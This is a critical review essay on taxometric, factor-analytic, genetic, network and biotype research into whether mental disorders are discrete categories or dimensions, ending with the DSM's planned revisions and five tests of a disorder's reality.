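Most taxometric studies have found that mental disorders are dimensional. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) searched for every peer-reviewed taxometric study up to January 2020 and found 279 articles containing 502 findings, each a conclusion about one variable in one sample. For 317 of the findings, from 183 articles, researchers had compared their data with simulations and reported a CCFI, the index that runs from 0 (dimensional) to 1 (categorical). Among these 317 findings, 240 (75.7%) favoured a dimension, 53 (16.7%) favoured a taxon and 24 (7.6%) were ambiguous.

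The pooled CCFI was .40 (95% confidence interval .37 to .42), but the individual values seem to form two clumps, a large one on the dimensional side and a small one on the categorical side. The pooled figure alone is therefore a little misleading, because it makes the typical result look nearly ambiguous.

The meta-analysis also covered variables that nobody considers disorders, such as personality traits, racist attitudes and interest in science. Their pooled CCFI was .36, against .42 for psychopathology, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). Haslam and colleagues write that their analysis "effectively erases the distinction between normal and abnormal" in latent structure. That claim is too strong, because narrowly missing significance is not evidence that there is no difference. But both averages are clearly on the dimensional side, which weakens the idea that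 diagnoses generally name discrete conditions.

| Type of variable | Findings with a CCFI | Taxonic findings | Mean CCFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality disorders (except schizotypy) | 35 | 1 | .30 |
| Somatoform disorders (physical complaints) | 6 | 0 | .33 |
| Anxiety disorders | 44 | 1 | .33 |
| Mood disorders | 25 | 5 | .39 |
| Schizotypy | 11 | 1 | .39 |
| Psychotic disorders | 9 | 1 | .41 |
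| Problems of conduct and impulse, including gambling | 15 | 4 | .42 |
| Substance use disorders | 19 | 8 | .49 |
| Eating disorders | 12 | 5 | .50 |
| Childhood disorders | 15 | 6 | .50 |
| Other disorders, including suicide risk and dementia | 7 | 3 | .50 |
| Normal personality, for comparison | 52 | 0 | .34 |

Average results did not clearly favour a taxon for any type of disorder. Mood, anxiety and personality disorders were clearly dimensional. Some studies of depression found a taxon, but more found a dimension.

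The averages near .5 are harder to interpret, partly because they combine conditions with different results. Childhood disorders, for instance, include attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which studies have consistently found to be dimensional, and autism, which most studies have reported to be categorical.

### How the field corrected itself

Older taxometric studies favoured taxa more often. Researchers obtained 185 of the 502 findings without simulated comparison data, mostly in older studies. Of these, 57.8% favoured a taxon, compared with 16.7% of the findings obtained with simulations. For anxiety disorders, 14 of 27 findings favoured a taxon without simulations, compared with 1 of 44 with them.

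Haslam and colleagues calculate that, after adjusting for the studies' subject matter, researchers were 4.88 times more likely to reach a dimensional conclusion if they used simulations. This figure must be an odds ratio rather than a ratio of probabilities, because more than a quarter of the older findings were dimensional, and 4.88 times that share would exceed 100%. The regression coefficient they report implies an odds ratio closer to 5.8.

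The evidence suggests that the simulations did not simply replace a bias towards categories with a bias towards dimensions. The CCFI was accurate on artificial data of known structure, at least under the conditions its developers tried. It also detects a category in real data where we have independent reason to expect one, since biological sex came out as a taxon in three separate findings. Simulations did not lower the number of categorical findings everywhere, and for childhood disorders it rose from 1 of 9 to 6 of 15.

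In an earlier review, *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2011) examined 311 findings. The original researchers had classified 38.9% of them as taxonic. After adjusting for weaknesses in the studies, including the lack of simulations, Haslam and colleagues estimated that the true figure was 14%. They still considered the evidence for taxa in schizotypy, substance use disorders and autism promising, though not definitive.

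Schizotypy then no longer appeared to be a taxon. Meehl had invented the method to detect it, and for many years it looked like the method's main success. Without simulations, 29 of 33 findings favoured a taxon, compared with only 1 of 11 with them.

None of these studies checked its curves against simulated data with the same skew, so the agreement of 29 results out of 33 is weaker evidence than such a high replication rate would normally be. Schizotypy questionnaires are probably more prone to this problem than most because they ask about magical beliefs and distorted perceptions, which most people seldom report. The scores are therefore heavily skewed and can look like evidence of a rare taxon. If this happened, each new study repeated the mistake without testing for it.

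The 11 newer findings on schizotypy do not exclude a category, since the confidence interval runs from .27 to .54, and Haslam and colleagues say only that it "seems prudent to infer" a dimension. A defender of Meehl could also argue that odd beliefs and social withdrawal are poor signs of the disposition Meehl had in mind. That would defend his hypothesis against the newer findings, but it would also remove most of the evidence for it, since the older studies used the same signs.

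### The remaining candidates

Haslam and colleagues then looked for variables that might still be taxa. They required at least two simulation-based taxonic findings from different research groups, and more taxonic findings than dimensional ones. Seven variables qualified: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger out of proportion to their cause), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk, pedophilia and biological sex. Nicotine addiction, sexual orientation and religious fundamentalism narrowly missed, because all the taxonic findings for each came from a single article.

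This was a lenient standard, as they acknowledge. Alcohol use disorder, explosive disorder, gambling, autism and suicide risk had one replication each. Pedophilia had four taxonic findings and three dimensional ones. Suicide risk would not have met the standard if they had counted a dimensional finding about suicidal thoughts. The list itself is slightly uncertain, since they include "alcohol dependence" among the candidates in one passage but write in another that no independent group has replicated it.

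The list is also odd. In Astral Codex Ten's *Ontology Of Psychiatric Conditions*, a practising psychiatrist objects that schizophrenia should be the most obvious taxon, since seemingly normal young adults can develop extreme hallucinations within weeks. The psychiatrist also dismisses intermittent explosive disorder as a label that psychiatrists made up for angry people.

Schizophrenia's absence is limited evidence that it is not a distinct illness. Only nine of the findings with a CCFI concern psychotic disorders, and they cover psychotic symptoms in general, paranoid delusions, and "negative" symptoms such as loss of motivation. Suspicion could range continuously from mild to paranoid across the population even if schizophrenia were a distinct illness. The objection to explosive disorder is also inconclusive, because psychiatrists can invent a label for practical reasons and still happen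 to pick out a real group, though one replication is little evidence that they did.

All the psychiatric candidates except autism involve a specific behaviour or preference, such as drinking, betting or sexual attraction to children. Haslam and colleagues connect this with Meehl's 1992 suggestion that some taxa are "environment-mold" taxa, whose members share a history of learning, whereas the members of a disease taxon share a biological cause.

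Suppose people vary smoothly in how much they enjoy betting. Most lose a little money and stop. A few respond to each loss by betting again to win the money back. After some years there are casual gamblers, compulsive gamblers and hardly anyone in between, although no gene or brain abnormality ever separated the two groups.

Astral Codex Ten describes a similar process in smoking, but treats it as a reason to distrust the taxonic result. People harmed by tobacco either quit or go on to smoke heavily, which leaves few troubled smokers in the middle. The essay calls the resulting division artificial. This seems wrong if the middle is empty, because the population would then have a real gap. But that gap would not show that heavy smokers had been a different kind of person from the start.

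All this is speculative, and not every compulsive habit fits. Excessive gaming presumably involves a similar vicious circle, but *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* reports a dimension in four representative surveys of German adolescents. Adolescents may not have had long enough to separate into groups, or the idea may be wrong.

### Autism and mixed samples

Autism is the only candidate that is also among the most widely researched disorders. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language impairment, with a final search in January 2026. All four studies that tested autism as a disorder favoured a category, while all five that tested ADHD as a disorder and both studies of language impairment favoured a dimension.

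However, all four autism studies used mixed samples. Some combined autistic people from clinics with people recruited elsewhere. Another sampled autistic children and their unaffected siblings, and another advertised through several channels, only some of which targeted autistic people. The review's simulations showed that recruiting patients separately can create a pseudotaxon.

Researchers can create the same kind of gap within a single sample by discarding the middle of the range, or by removing healthy people so that patients make up a larger share. Even a sample of only patients can mislead researchers about whether a disorder has subtypes. Suppose that children qualify for a diagnosis of dyslexia by doing badly on either of two reading tests. The sample will include many children who did badly on one test and none who did well on both, so there may appear to be two types of dyslexia.

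It is hard to tell how much of the evidence that autism is a category comes from mixing. Toffalini and colleagues found that 20 of 31 analyses with evident or suspected mixing favoured a category, compared with 8 of 54 where mixing was unlikely. But most of the mixed samples came from autism studies, so the same numbers would appear if autism were a real taxon and mixing had no effect.

In their 2020 meta-analysis, Haslam and colleagues recorded whether each study had merged two samples. Once they had allowed for the type of variable, merging had no detectable effect on the CCFI. This is puzzling given the simulations. Perhaps many of the mergers were harmless, since combining two groups of students, for example, leaves no gap between them. CCFI values were higher where researchers had discarded the middle of a sample. The estimated effect would raise a typical CCFI from .40 to about .65,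 but few studies had done this and the result could be chance (p = .08).

*Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a 2022 study, tested both autism and ADHD, and its results seem at first to separate the two explanations. The CCFI was .76 for autistic and typically developing children together, .35 for children with ADHD and typically developing children, and .49 for children with ADHD and autistic children. If combining diagnosed and undiagnosed children were enough to create a taxon, combining children with ADHD and typically developing children should have produced one too.

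But the comparison was uneven, because two of the three indicators came from a questionnaire about autistic traits and only one measured hyperactivity. ADHD is also a fairly common diagnosis, so children who have it may be less extreme, and a mixed sample may have a smaller gap in the middle.

Large samples have not solved the problem either. *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* (2023) analysed as many as 16,755 people at once and found a category. According to Toffalini and colleagues, some indicators separated the groups by only 0.57 standard deviations, less than half the recommended minimum, and correlations within the groups reached .73, against a recommended maximum of .30. The only autism result they consider relatively unbiased came from an analysis of unaffected siblings alone, few of whom should belong to an autism taxon.

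Autism therefore remains a candidate, but four positive studies out of four are much weaker evidence than they appear. A better test would recruit all participants from the general population in the same way. If 1% of people were autistic, researchers would need about 5,000 participants to include the 50 taxon members that the guidelines recommend.

### Suicide risk and other studies since 2020

The case that suicide risk is a category has weakened further. Clinicians often sort patients into high-risk and low-risk groups because they lack the resources to give everyone the same attention, so it matters whether two such groups exist. *Sex differences in the latent structure of suicide risk* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts six earlier taxometric analyses, of which two favoured a category and four a dimension. Suicide risk was on the list because most findings about it were taxonic,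 but by this count most are not.

The inconclusive results in *Persistently ambiguous* came from two groups of adults recruited online, with average CCFIs of .46 and .45. In both groups, the MAMBAC results leaned towards a category (.58 and .59) and the MAXEIG results towards a dimension (.36 in both). The paper also cites an earlier meta-analysis of suicidal ideation with a mean CCFI of .48.

Park and colleagues thought the disagreement might arise because researchers had combined suicidal thoughts with readiness to act on them, and men with women. They studied 1,052 outpatients with mood disorders at a hospital in Seoul. For suicidal thoughts, they used indicators such as how long the thoughts lasted and whether patients felt that their death would be a relief to others. For readiness to act, they used current planning, the number of past attempts, and whether anything had held the patient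 back. The average CCFIs were:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | .49 | .31 |
| Readiness to act | .60 | .38 |

Only men's readiness to act looked categorical, and even there the procedures gave conflicting results, with .70 from MAMBAC, .66 from MAXEIG and .45 from L-Mode. The estimated taxon contained 63% of the men, and a high-risk group that large would do little to help a clinic decide whom to see first. The result may still be real, but it was the only positive one in four tests and needs replication before anyone bases a theory of sex differences on it.

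Other recent work also supports a dimensional view. For example, *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* (2021) found that these traits, a lack of guilt and empathy that psychologists associate with serious antisocial behaviour, vary by degree.

### What these studies could have missed

The median sample in the 2020 meta-analysis was about 965 people. If a disorder affected 1% of the population, a sample of that size would contain about ten people with it, far too few for a taxometric procedure to detect a taxon. Some of the dimensional findings might therefore come from studies that missed a rare taxon.

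Haslam and colleagues give four reasons to doubt this:

- Taxometric researchers know that rare taxa require large samples.
- Samples have grown over the years, while results have become more dimensional.
- Within the meta-analysis, larger samples had slightly lower CCFIs (though not significantly), whereas they should have had higher ones if small samples were hiding taxa.
- Studies of disorders in clinical samples, where disorders are common, had an average CCFI of .40, almost the same as the .41 in community samples.

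The first reason carries little weight, because researchers can know about a requirement and still fail to meet it. The comparison of clinical and community samples is much better evidence, although if nearly everyone in a clinical sample has the disorder, there are too few people without it for a taxon to stand out. An average over many disorders also cannot rule out a taxon in any particular one.

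Researchers have tested this objection more directly for some conditions. Toffalini and colleagues describe a study of people referred to a clinic, about 72% of whom had ADHD, in which the result was still dimensional. In a study of language impairment, the result stayed dimensional when the researcher increased the putative taxon to about 100 children, or 16% to 17% of the sample. The objection probably still mostly applies to disorders that are both rare and little studied with these methods, including schizophrenia.

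Lubke and Miller raise the more general difficulty that results depend on the people and symptoms studied. Hallucinations are common on a psychiatric ward and rare among students, so a question about them may distinguish well between patients but hardly at all between students. Taxometric analysis can settle only the structure of certain symptoms in certain people, not the structure of "depression" in general. A community survey might show that low mood is dimensional and still miss a distinct form of severe depression because hardly anyone with it took part.

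The choice between a category and a dimension may be too narrow. Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) argue in *Kinds versus continua* that the two possibilities are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Factor mixture models combine them, and in a grade-of-membership model a person can belong partly to several groups, for example 70% to one and 30% to another.

They also discuss models of change over time, in which a disorder can be continuous for some people and categorical for others. As stress increases, Anna's symptoms might worsen gradually, while Ben's stay mild up to a certain point and then suddenly become severe. Ben is either well or ill, with no stable state in between. Yet researchers who surveyed thousands of people like Anna and Ben on a single day could find someone at every level of severity and conclude that the disorder is continuous. To detect the difference,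 they would have to measure the same people repeatedly, or change something experimentally and see whether symptoms shift smoothly or jump.

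## Can a mental disorder be real without being a discrete category?

Mental disorders can be real even if they vary by degree, as most taxometric results suggest they do. Short-sightedness also varies by degree, yet it has a physical cause (usually an eyeball that has grown too long), a typical course through childhood, and a treatment that works. Even if most mental disorders are continuous too, researchers still have to find out what produces the symptoms.

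Psychiatric researchers have pursued four main answers: broad dimensions that span many diagnoses, genes that raise the risk of several disorders at once, symptoms that cause one another, and biological subtypes that cut across the diagnoses. More than one of these could be true. For instance, genes might raise risk by making a person's symptoms reinforce one another more strongly.

### Dimensions that span diagnoses

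More than half of people with one psychiatric diagnosis will receive a second or third in their lifetime, according to a review cited in Harvard Gazette's *New research finds 5 genetic signatures shared by 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025). So much overlap would be unlikely if the diagnoses named unrelated illnesses. In 2017, a group of researchers proposed a different classification based on this overlap, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP). Its lowest level consists of narrow symptoms and traits. The next levels are syndromes, which correspond roughly to the DSM's diagnoses, then subfactors such as fear and distress, then broad spectra such as "internalizing", which covers depression and anxiety. The top level is the general factor of psychopathology, or "p factor", a dimension that spans nearly all mental disorder. A patient gets a score on each dimension instead of a yes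 or no for each disorder.

Researchers derive such dimensions by factor analysis, in which they look for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations among many observed ones. Each diagnosis has a loading on each factor, a number that measures how strongly the two are related. With a single factor, the model's implied correlation between two diagnoses is the product of their loadings. Ringwald, Forbes and Wright (2021), in *Meta-analysis of structural evidence for the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) model*, report a one-factor solution with loadings of .58 for major depression, .52 for panic disorder and .34 for alcohol use disorder. This implies a correlation of .58 × .52 = .30 between depression and panic disorder, and .20 between depression and alcohol use disorder. If the observed correlations differ too much from these products, the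 analyst adds another factor.

The meta-analysis pooled 35 studies, with 120,596 participants and 23 diagnoses. HiTOP had been based on a narrative review, so much of it had never been tested directly with statistics. The meta-analysis found five factors that closely resembled HiTOP's spectra: internalizing, thought disorder (psychotic symptoms and odd beliefs), detachment (social withdrawal), antagonism, and disinhibition, which includes substance use. Major depression loaded .72 on internalizing and hardly at all on the other four.

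Ringwald and colleagues conclude that the model fits the data well, but it missed two of their own benchmarks. The comparative fit index, which measures how much the model improves on one with no correlations, was .92 against a target of .95. The root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, was .07 against a maximum of .06. A third index easily met its benchmark. A bigger problem is that they got an interpretable five-factor solution only after dropping bipolar disorder and dependent personality disorder. They attribute the problem with bipolar disorder to limited data, since only two studies had assessed it alongside the personality disorders that make up antagonism. They may be right, but bipolar disorder, a major mental illness, still has no settled place in the model.

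Researchers compared several ways of grouping 39 psychiatric diagnoses, using the health records of 127,963 people in All of Us, an American research programme, who had at least one such diagnosis. A model with six correlated factors fit best: fear, distress, externalizing (such as conduct problems), substance use, thought problems and neurodevelopmental disorders. The results were almost identical in random halves of the sample. The model also fit better than 1,000 random assignments of diagnoses to factors, though that is an easy standard to beat. Fear and distress were barely distinguishable in these records, with a correlation of .90, and moving a disputed disorder from one factor to another often made little difference to the fit.

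When the researchers split the same records, models with a general factor gave unstable loadings, which seemed to be evidence against such a factor. But everyone in the sample had at least one diagnosis, so anyone without depression had another diagnosis. This lowers the correlations among diagnoses and could make a general factor harder to detect.

### Whether the p factor causes anything

Even an excellent fit would not show that a factor causes the symptoms. A stock market index, for example, is a weighted sum of share prices. It correlates with nearly every share in it and summarises much of the market's movement that day in a single number, but it did not cause the share prices to rise.

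Fried, Greene and Eaton make a similar case in *The p factor is the sum of its parts, for now* (2021). They used an American survey that questioned 43,093 people and then 34,653 of them again. They estimated p with two standard models and found that it correlated at .87 to 1.00 with a plain count of each person's diagnoses. The count was also slightly more stable across the two waves than p from one of the models (.44 against .40). They conclude that p measures severity, much as the number of flu symptoms does, and that it is "an effect that needs to be explained". Any set of measurements that all correlate positively will yield a general factor, whatever made them correlate.

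Defenders of p have answered a slightly different objection. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* shows that three kinds of factor model rank people almost identically, so p is not a by-product of one technique. But we would also expect this if each model recovered the sum. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* defends p as a measurement and argues only that a genetic cause is possible.

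Critics want evidence beyond model fit. *A Critical Evaluation of the P-Factor Literature* (2023) objects that researchers have mistaken good fit for validity. Van Bork and colleagues point out that several very similar models can fit the same correlations, and that the true model may not be a factor model. A supporter of HiTOP can accept these points and still prefer dimensions as descriptions. It is less certain what the dimensions describe, since *Uncovering the structure of psychopathology through large scale text analysis* recovered a similar structure from 87,007 Reddit posts.

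### Genes that several disorders share

Researchers can use genetic data to look for causes behind the correlations, because a person's genes are fixed before any symptoms appear. The largest study so far, by Andrew Grotzinger, a psychologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in December 2025 and covers 14 disorders. The Mental Elf's *Shared genetic patterns found across 14 psychiatric disorders* gives the number of diagnosed people as 1,056,201. The comparison group was about five million people without a diagnosis.

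The analysis had three main steps:

1. For each disorder, the researchers tested millions of common genetic variants to see which ones were more frequent among people with the disorder than among people without it.
2. For each pair of disorders, they estimated a genetic correlation, which is high if the variants that raise the risk of one also tend to raise the risk of the other. Two disorders can have a high genetic correlation even if researchers studied them in different people, so patients with both diagnoses need not be the explanation.
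3. They ran a factor analysis on the genetic correlations.

Five factors came out of it:

| Genetic factor | Disorders |
|---|---|
| Compulsive | Anorexia, obsessive-compulsive disorder, Tourette's syndrome, and to a lesser extent anxiety |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder |
| Neurodevelopmental | Autism, ADHD, and more loosely Tourette's syndrome |
| Internalizing | Post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety |
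| Substance use | Alcohol, nicotine, cannabis and opioid disorders, and partly ADHD |

CU Boulder's *Research finds many psychiatric disorders are influenced by five genetic factors* (2026) reports that the factors account, on average, for about two thirds of each disorder's common genetic variation. This is much less than two thirds of the risk. If common variants explained 12% of the differences in people's liability to a disorder, the factors would explain about 8%, and other influences, such as rare variants and life events, would explain the rest. The researchers also linked 238 regions of the genome to the factors.

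About 70% of the genetic signal for schizophrenia is also associated with bipolar disorder, although clinicians have long treated the two as very different and seldom diagnose both in one person. Depression and anxiety look almost identical genetically. Grotzinger still considers it too early to merge any diagnoses. Shared genes may act early in the causal chain, for example on a general tendency to feel distress, and unshared genes or a person's life could then determine which disorder develops.

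The internalizing factor loads .95 on the genetic version of p, the "general" factor, so the two share about 90% of their variance. This also suggests that p is more like a proneness to distress, which many disorders involve, than a vulnerability to every disorder.

The five-factor structure has held up reasonably well on newer data. In *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders*, researchers refitted a model with the same five groups and obtained a comparative fit index of .97. A second index, the average size of the model's errors, was .10, above the limit of .08 that Ringwald and colleagues use. Both this model and the *Nature* study cover only people of European ancestry, because no other group had enough data for all 14 disorders.

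The most serious objection is that two disorders can be genetically correlated because of who has children with whom. Suppose that some variants affect only depression and others affect only alcohol problems. If people prone to depression often have children with people prone to drinking, the children will tend to inherit both sets of variants. After a few generations the two sets occur together in the population, and the disorders are genetically correlated even though no variant affects both. Geneticists can look for this by checking whether a person's risk variants on odd-numbered chromosomes predict those on even-numbered ones, which they would not if people chose partners at random.

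People do choose partners in this way. In *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health*, the typical correlation between partners was .13 for different conditions and .14 for the same condition. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* argues that such pairing alone could explain many of the genetic correlations between depression and other disorders, and that a small rate of misdiagnosis would raise those correlations further.

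Ayorech, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *The structure of psychiatric comorbidity without selection and assortative mating*, tested the objection on 25,293 Norwegian families in which both parents and a child had given DNA. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. Subtracting what the parents' genes would predict isolates this random part, which the parents' choice of each other cannot have influenced. The researchers computed genetic risk scores for 11 disorders and traits and ran the factor analysis with and without the subtraction, and the same structure fitted best both times.

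The reply is good but incomplete. To compute a risk score for depression, a researcher weights each variant by its association with depression in earlier population studies. If partner choice or misdiagnosis had distorted those studies, a variant that affects only drinking would have some weight in the depression score. The scores for depression and drinking would then share variants, and so correlate, even within a family.

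None of these results point to a boundary between the ill and the well. Genetic risk is spread across thousands of variants with tiny effects, so people differ in it by degree. *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that people in the top tenth of genetic risk for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the odds of the diagnosis compared with other people. If about 1% of other people have schizophrenia, then nearly 98% of the high-risk group do not have it.

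### Symptoms that cause one another

Dimensions and shared genes are both compatible with the ordinary medical picture, in which an underlying cause produces the symptoms, as a virus produces both fever and cough. Around 2010 the Dutch psychologists Denny Borsboom and Angélique Cramer, with colleagues in Amsterdam, developed an alternative in which a disorder consists of symptoms that sustain one another. For example, worry keeps a person awake, lack of sleep causes fatigue, and fatigue makes it harder to work, which gives the person more to worry about. On this account, there may be no separate thing called "depression" that causes the symptoms. The account also makes overlap between diagnoses unsurprising, because insomnia and fatigue are symptoms of both depression and generalised anxiety, and one disorder can lead to the other through them.

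If a single cause produces all the symptoms of depression, it matters little which ones a patient has, because they are more or less interchangeable signs of that cause. If the symptoms instead cause one another in a network, a patient whose insomnia leads to other symptoms has a different problem from one whose guilt does. The 3,703 patients in the STAR\*D treatment trial (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression) had 1,030 symptom profiles. That is an average of 3.6 patients per profile, according to *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, and 41.5% of the patients had a profile that appeared no more than five times. Yet every patient received the same drug, citalopram, at the first stage of the trial, according to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*.

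These counts do not show which theory is right, because a single cause can also have varied effects. Patients look more alike when researchers count only the nine criteria. In an interview study cited in *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*, nine combinations of these criteria accounted for 40% of the patients.

The network account has an unusual consequence for the question of discreteness. A small model shows how symptoms that feed one another can turn a smooth change in circumstances into a sudden change in health. Take three symptoms, insomnia, fatigue and low mood, each either on or off. Each day, every symptom receives a push equal to the current level of stress, plus 1 for each of the other two symptoms that was on the day before. The symptom is on if the push is at least 2.5 and off if it is less. Stress can take any value, and we raise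 it slowly from 0 to 3 and then lower it again, starting from good health:

| Stress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on each symptom on reaching this level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Symptoms on afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

No symptoms appear until stress passes 2.5, and then all three appear at once. They persist until stress drops below 0.5, because each symptom now gets an extra push of 2 from the others. Between 0.5 and 2.5 the system has two stable states, and a person's history determines which one they are in. So if two people have the same possible symptoms, the same thresholds and the same stress today, one can have all three symptoms while the other has none.

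If we remove the feedback and give the symptoms different thresholds, say 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, they appear one at a time as stress rises and disappear one at a time as it falls. The model therefore produces something like a category when feedback is strong and a continuum when there is none. We use an on-off rule to keep the arithmetic easy, but symptoms that vary by degree can also jump if they reinforce one another strongly enough.

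The ill people in this model have no gene, germ or lesion that the well people lack. A taxometric analysis of many such people might find a gap between the ill and the well, but researchers looking for its cause would find only stress, which varies smoothly, and a loop that everybody has.

The model also suggests that treating one symptom can stop the others. Suppose a sleeping pill prevents insomnia for a few days at stress 1. Fatigue and low mood then each get a push of only 1 + 1 = 2, so they stop too, and the patient stays well without the pill. At stress 2, the same pill fails because the other symptoms still get a push of 3, and insomnia returns when the patient stops taking it.

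A one-time survey can hardly show whether mental health problems share a common cause or worsen one another, because factor models and network models can describe the same correlations equally well. Aristodemou, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism*, therefore compared the two theories on changes over time. They followed 1,482 young people in Zurich, measured at about 13, 15, 17 and 20, and 6,443 older adults in a European survey. If problems worsen one another, a teenager with high aggression at 13 should show a larger increase in, say, anxiety by 15 than their anxiety at 13 alone would predict. If all problems come from one cause, they should rise and fall with that cause.

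For the teenagers, the model with mutual influence fitted better. This is only weak support for the theory, because its central and most distinctive prediction failed: the influences between different kinds of problem were not mostly positive. The results for depression in the older adults were ambiguous. But measurements two or three years apart would probably miss a loop from bad sleep to fatigue and back, which takes days.

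An experiment would be a more direct test. If symptoms cause one another, relieving one should also relieve those that depend on it. If they share a cause, relieving one should leave the rest unchanged, as cough syrup does not lower a fever. The treatment must act directly on only one symptom. Many antidepressants make people sleepy, so one that improved sleep first and mood later might have affected each one separately.

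### Biological subtypes

The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network for Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), an American research consortium, grouped patients by laboratory tests instead of symptoms. Its researchers recruited people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychosis, and schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania. They recorded the patients' electrical brain activity and eye movements and tested their thinking and memory. They then used a statistical clustering procedure to sort the patients by their results, without using their diagnoses. This produced three "biotypes" that cut across the three diagnoses.

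*Volume and Tempo* reports that the pattern replicated in an independent group of patients. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the biotypes are separate groups. If a clustering procedure divides a thousand men into three groups by height, it will divide the next thousand at nearly the same heights, even though there are no gaps between short, medium and tall men. A smooth distribution can yield stable clusters as long as researchers use the same measurements and method.

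Brain structure provides a harder test of the biotypes because it was not used to create them. *Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* used scans of 557 patients and 251 healthy people to train classifiers, each to distinguish one group of patients from the healthy people. Accuracy was .70, .65 and .56 for the three biotypes, and .64, .64 and .59 for schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder. The biotypes averaged .64 and the diagnoses .62, so as a set the biotypes did hardly better than the diagnoses they are meant to improve on. Biotype 1 was the exception, as its classifier was the only one that did not also pick out patients in the other groups more often than chance.

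The biotypes may also partly reflect severity. *Brain gray matter network organization in psychotic disorders* reports that brain alterations are greatest in Biotype 1 and minimal in Biotype 3, as one would expect if the clustering had divided a single scale. *Volume and Tempo* provides evidence against a single scale, reporting that the biotypes differ in several respects, including background brain activity and cognitive performance. But these differences could still lie along several dimensions, with no gaps along any of them.

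*Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes* concedes that the biotypes depend on the variables and methods used to define them, and says that the final test will be whether they help doctors choose treatments that improve patients' outcomes. Early evidence hints that patients with low background brain activity respond better to the drug clozapine, but this needs confirmation.

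### When a diagnosis changes the people it describes

All four research programmes assume that patients stay the same while researchers classify them. Ian Hacking cast doubt on that assumption by describing a looping effect, in which people change in response to a diagnosis until experts have to revise it.

Multiple personality, which the DSM now calls dissociative identity disorder, was Hacking's main case. It was rare in the early 1970s. After a bestselling book about one patient and an entry in the DSM in 1980, North American clinicians diagnosed thousands of people. By Hacking's account, early patients typically had two or three personalities, and within about a decade the average was seventeen. Therapists had come to expect more personalities and asked about them, and patients had learned what having the condition was like.

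Less dramatic loops probably affect common diagnoses. Suppose a young man learns he has social anxiety disorder and begins to refuse invitations because he believes parties are bad for someone with his condition. He never finds out that he could have coped, and his fear grows. In symptom network terms, the diagnosis has become part of the loop. The diagnosis can also help, if it makes him less ashamed and he seeks treatment.

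Looping also complicates the statistical evidence. If patients have read the checklist, they may notice and report its symptoms more readily, and those symptoms will then correlate more strongly. A factor analysis or taxometric study could therefore find a coherent disorder partly because of the manual's influence on patients. Comparing people before and after a diagnosis became widely known, or in places where it is and isn't familiar, would help to show how large that influence is. The suffering is real either way, but looping makes it less safe to assume that findings about people who had a diagnosis in 1985 hold for people who have it now.

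### What the DSM plans to keep

On 28 January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association released five papers on the future of the DSM. These are proposals, and WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the association has set no strict timeline. It wants an online manual that it can update continuously, and may change the "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific". American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) lists four parts of a future assessment:

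- the patient's circumstances, including income, development, daily functioning and quality of life
- biological measures
- diagnoses, at varying levels of detail and severity
- symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

The third part keeps the categories, but a clinician could record just a broad one, such as psychosis, when there is too little information to be more specific. The fourth part gives dimensions a regular place in the assessment. The current edition also has scales for symptoms that cross diagnoses, but it prints them in a back section that most clinicians treat as optional. The biological part would be nearly empty at first, because outside Alzheimer's disease no biological test is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis.

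The committee accepts that its diagnoses are not natural kinds, as Aftab reports in Psychiatric Times. It keeps the diagnoses mainly because doctors have to choose among a limited set of actions. That is a good reason to have cut-offs, but a weaker reason to have only one per disorder. A clinic might offer talking therapy above a score of 10 on a depression scale and consider hospital admission above 25. It could set each cut-off to suit the treatment decision without having to settle who "has" depression.

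Aftab also objects that the existing thresholds do not clearly optimise anything, unlike the one for high blood pressure. Robert Spitzer, who led the 1980 revision, explained the five-symptom rule for depression by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". This weakens the defence of major depression as a practical kind, because that defence needs evidence that the five-symptom threshold works better than others would. Aftab wants the manual to give whatever evidence supports each threshold and to include HiTOP in an appendix. A harsher commentary, Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), criticises the committee for again largely ignoring validity.

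### Five tests of reality

"Is this disorder real?" has turned out to be several questions, and evidence on one often settles nothing about the others.

| Test | What researchers have to find out | How a grouping can pass misleadingly |
|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | Are there fewer people in between than a continuum would produce? | The researchers recruited patients and healthy people separately |
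| Causal basis | Do the members share something that produces their symptoms? | A factor fits the correlations, but it is only their summary |
| Prediction | Does membership forecast facts that played no part in defining the group? | A plain symptom count would have forecast them equally well |
| Stability | Does the same grouping return in new samples, with new measurements and in later decades? | The same method cuts the same continuum at the same points |
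| Response to intervention | Does membership show who will benefit from a treatment? | The treatment would have helped everyone equally |

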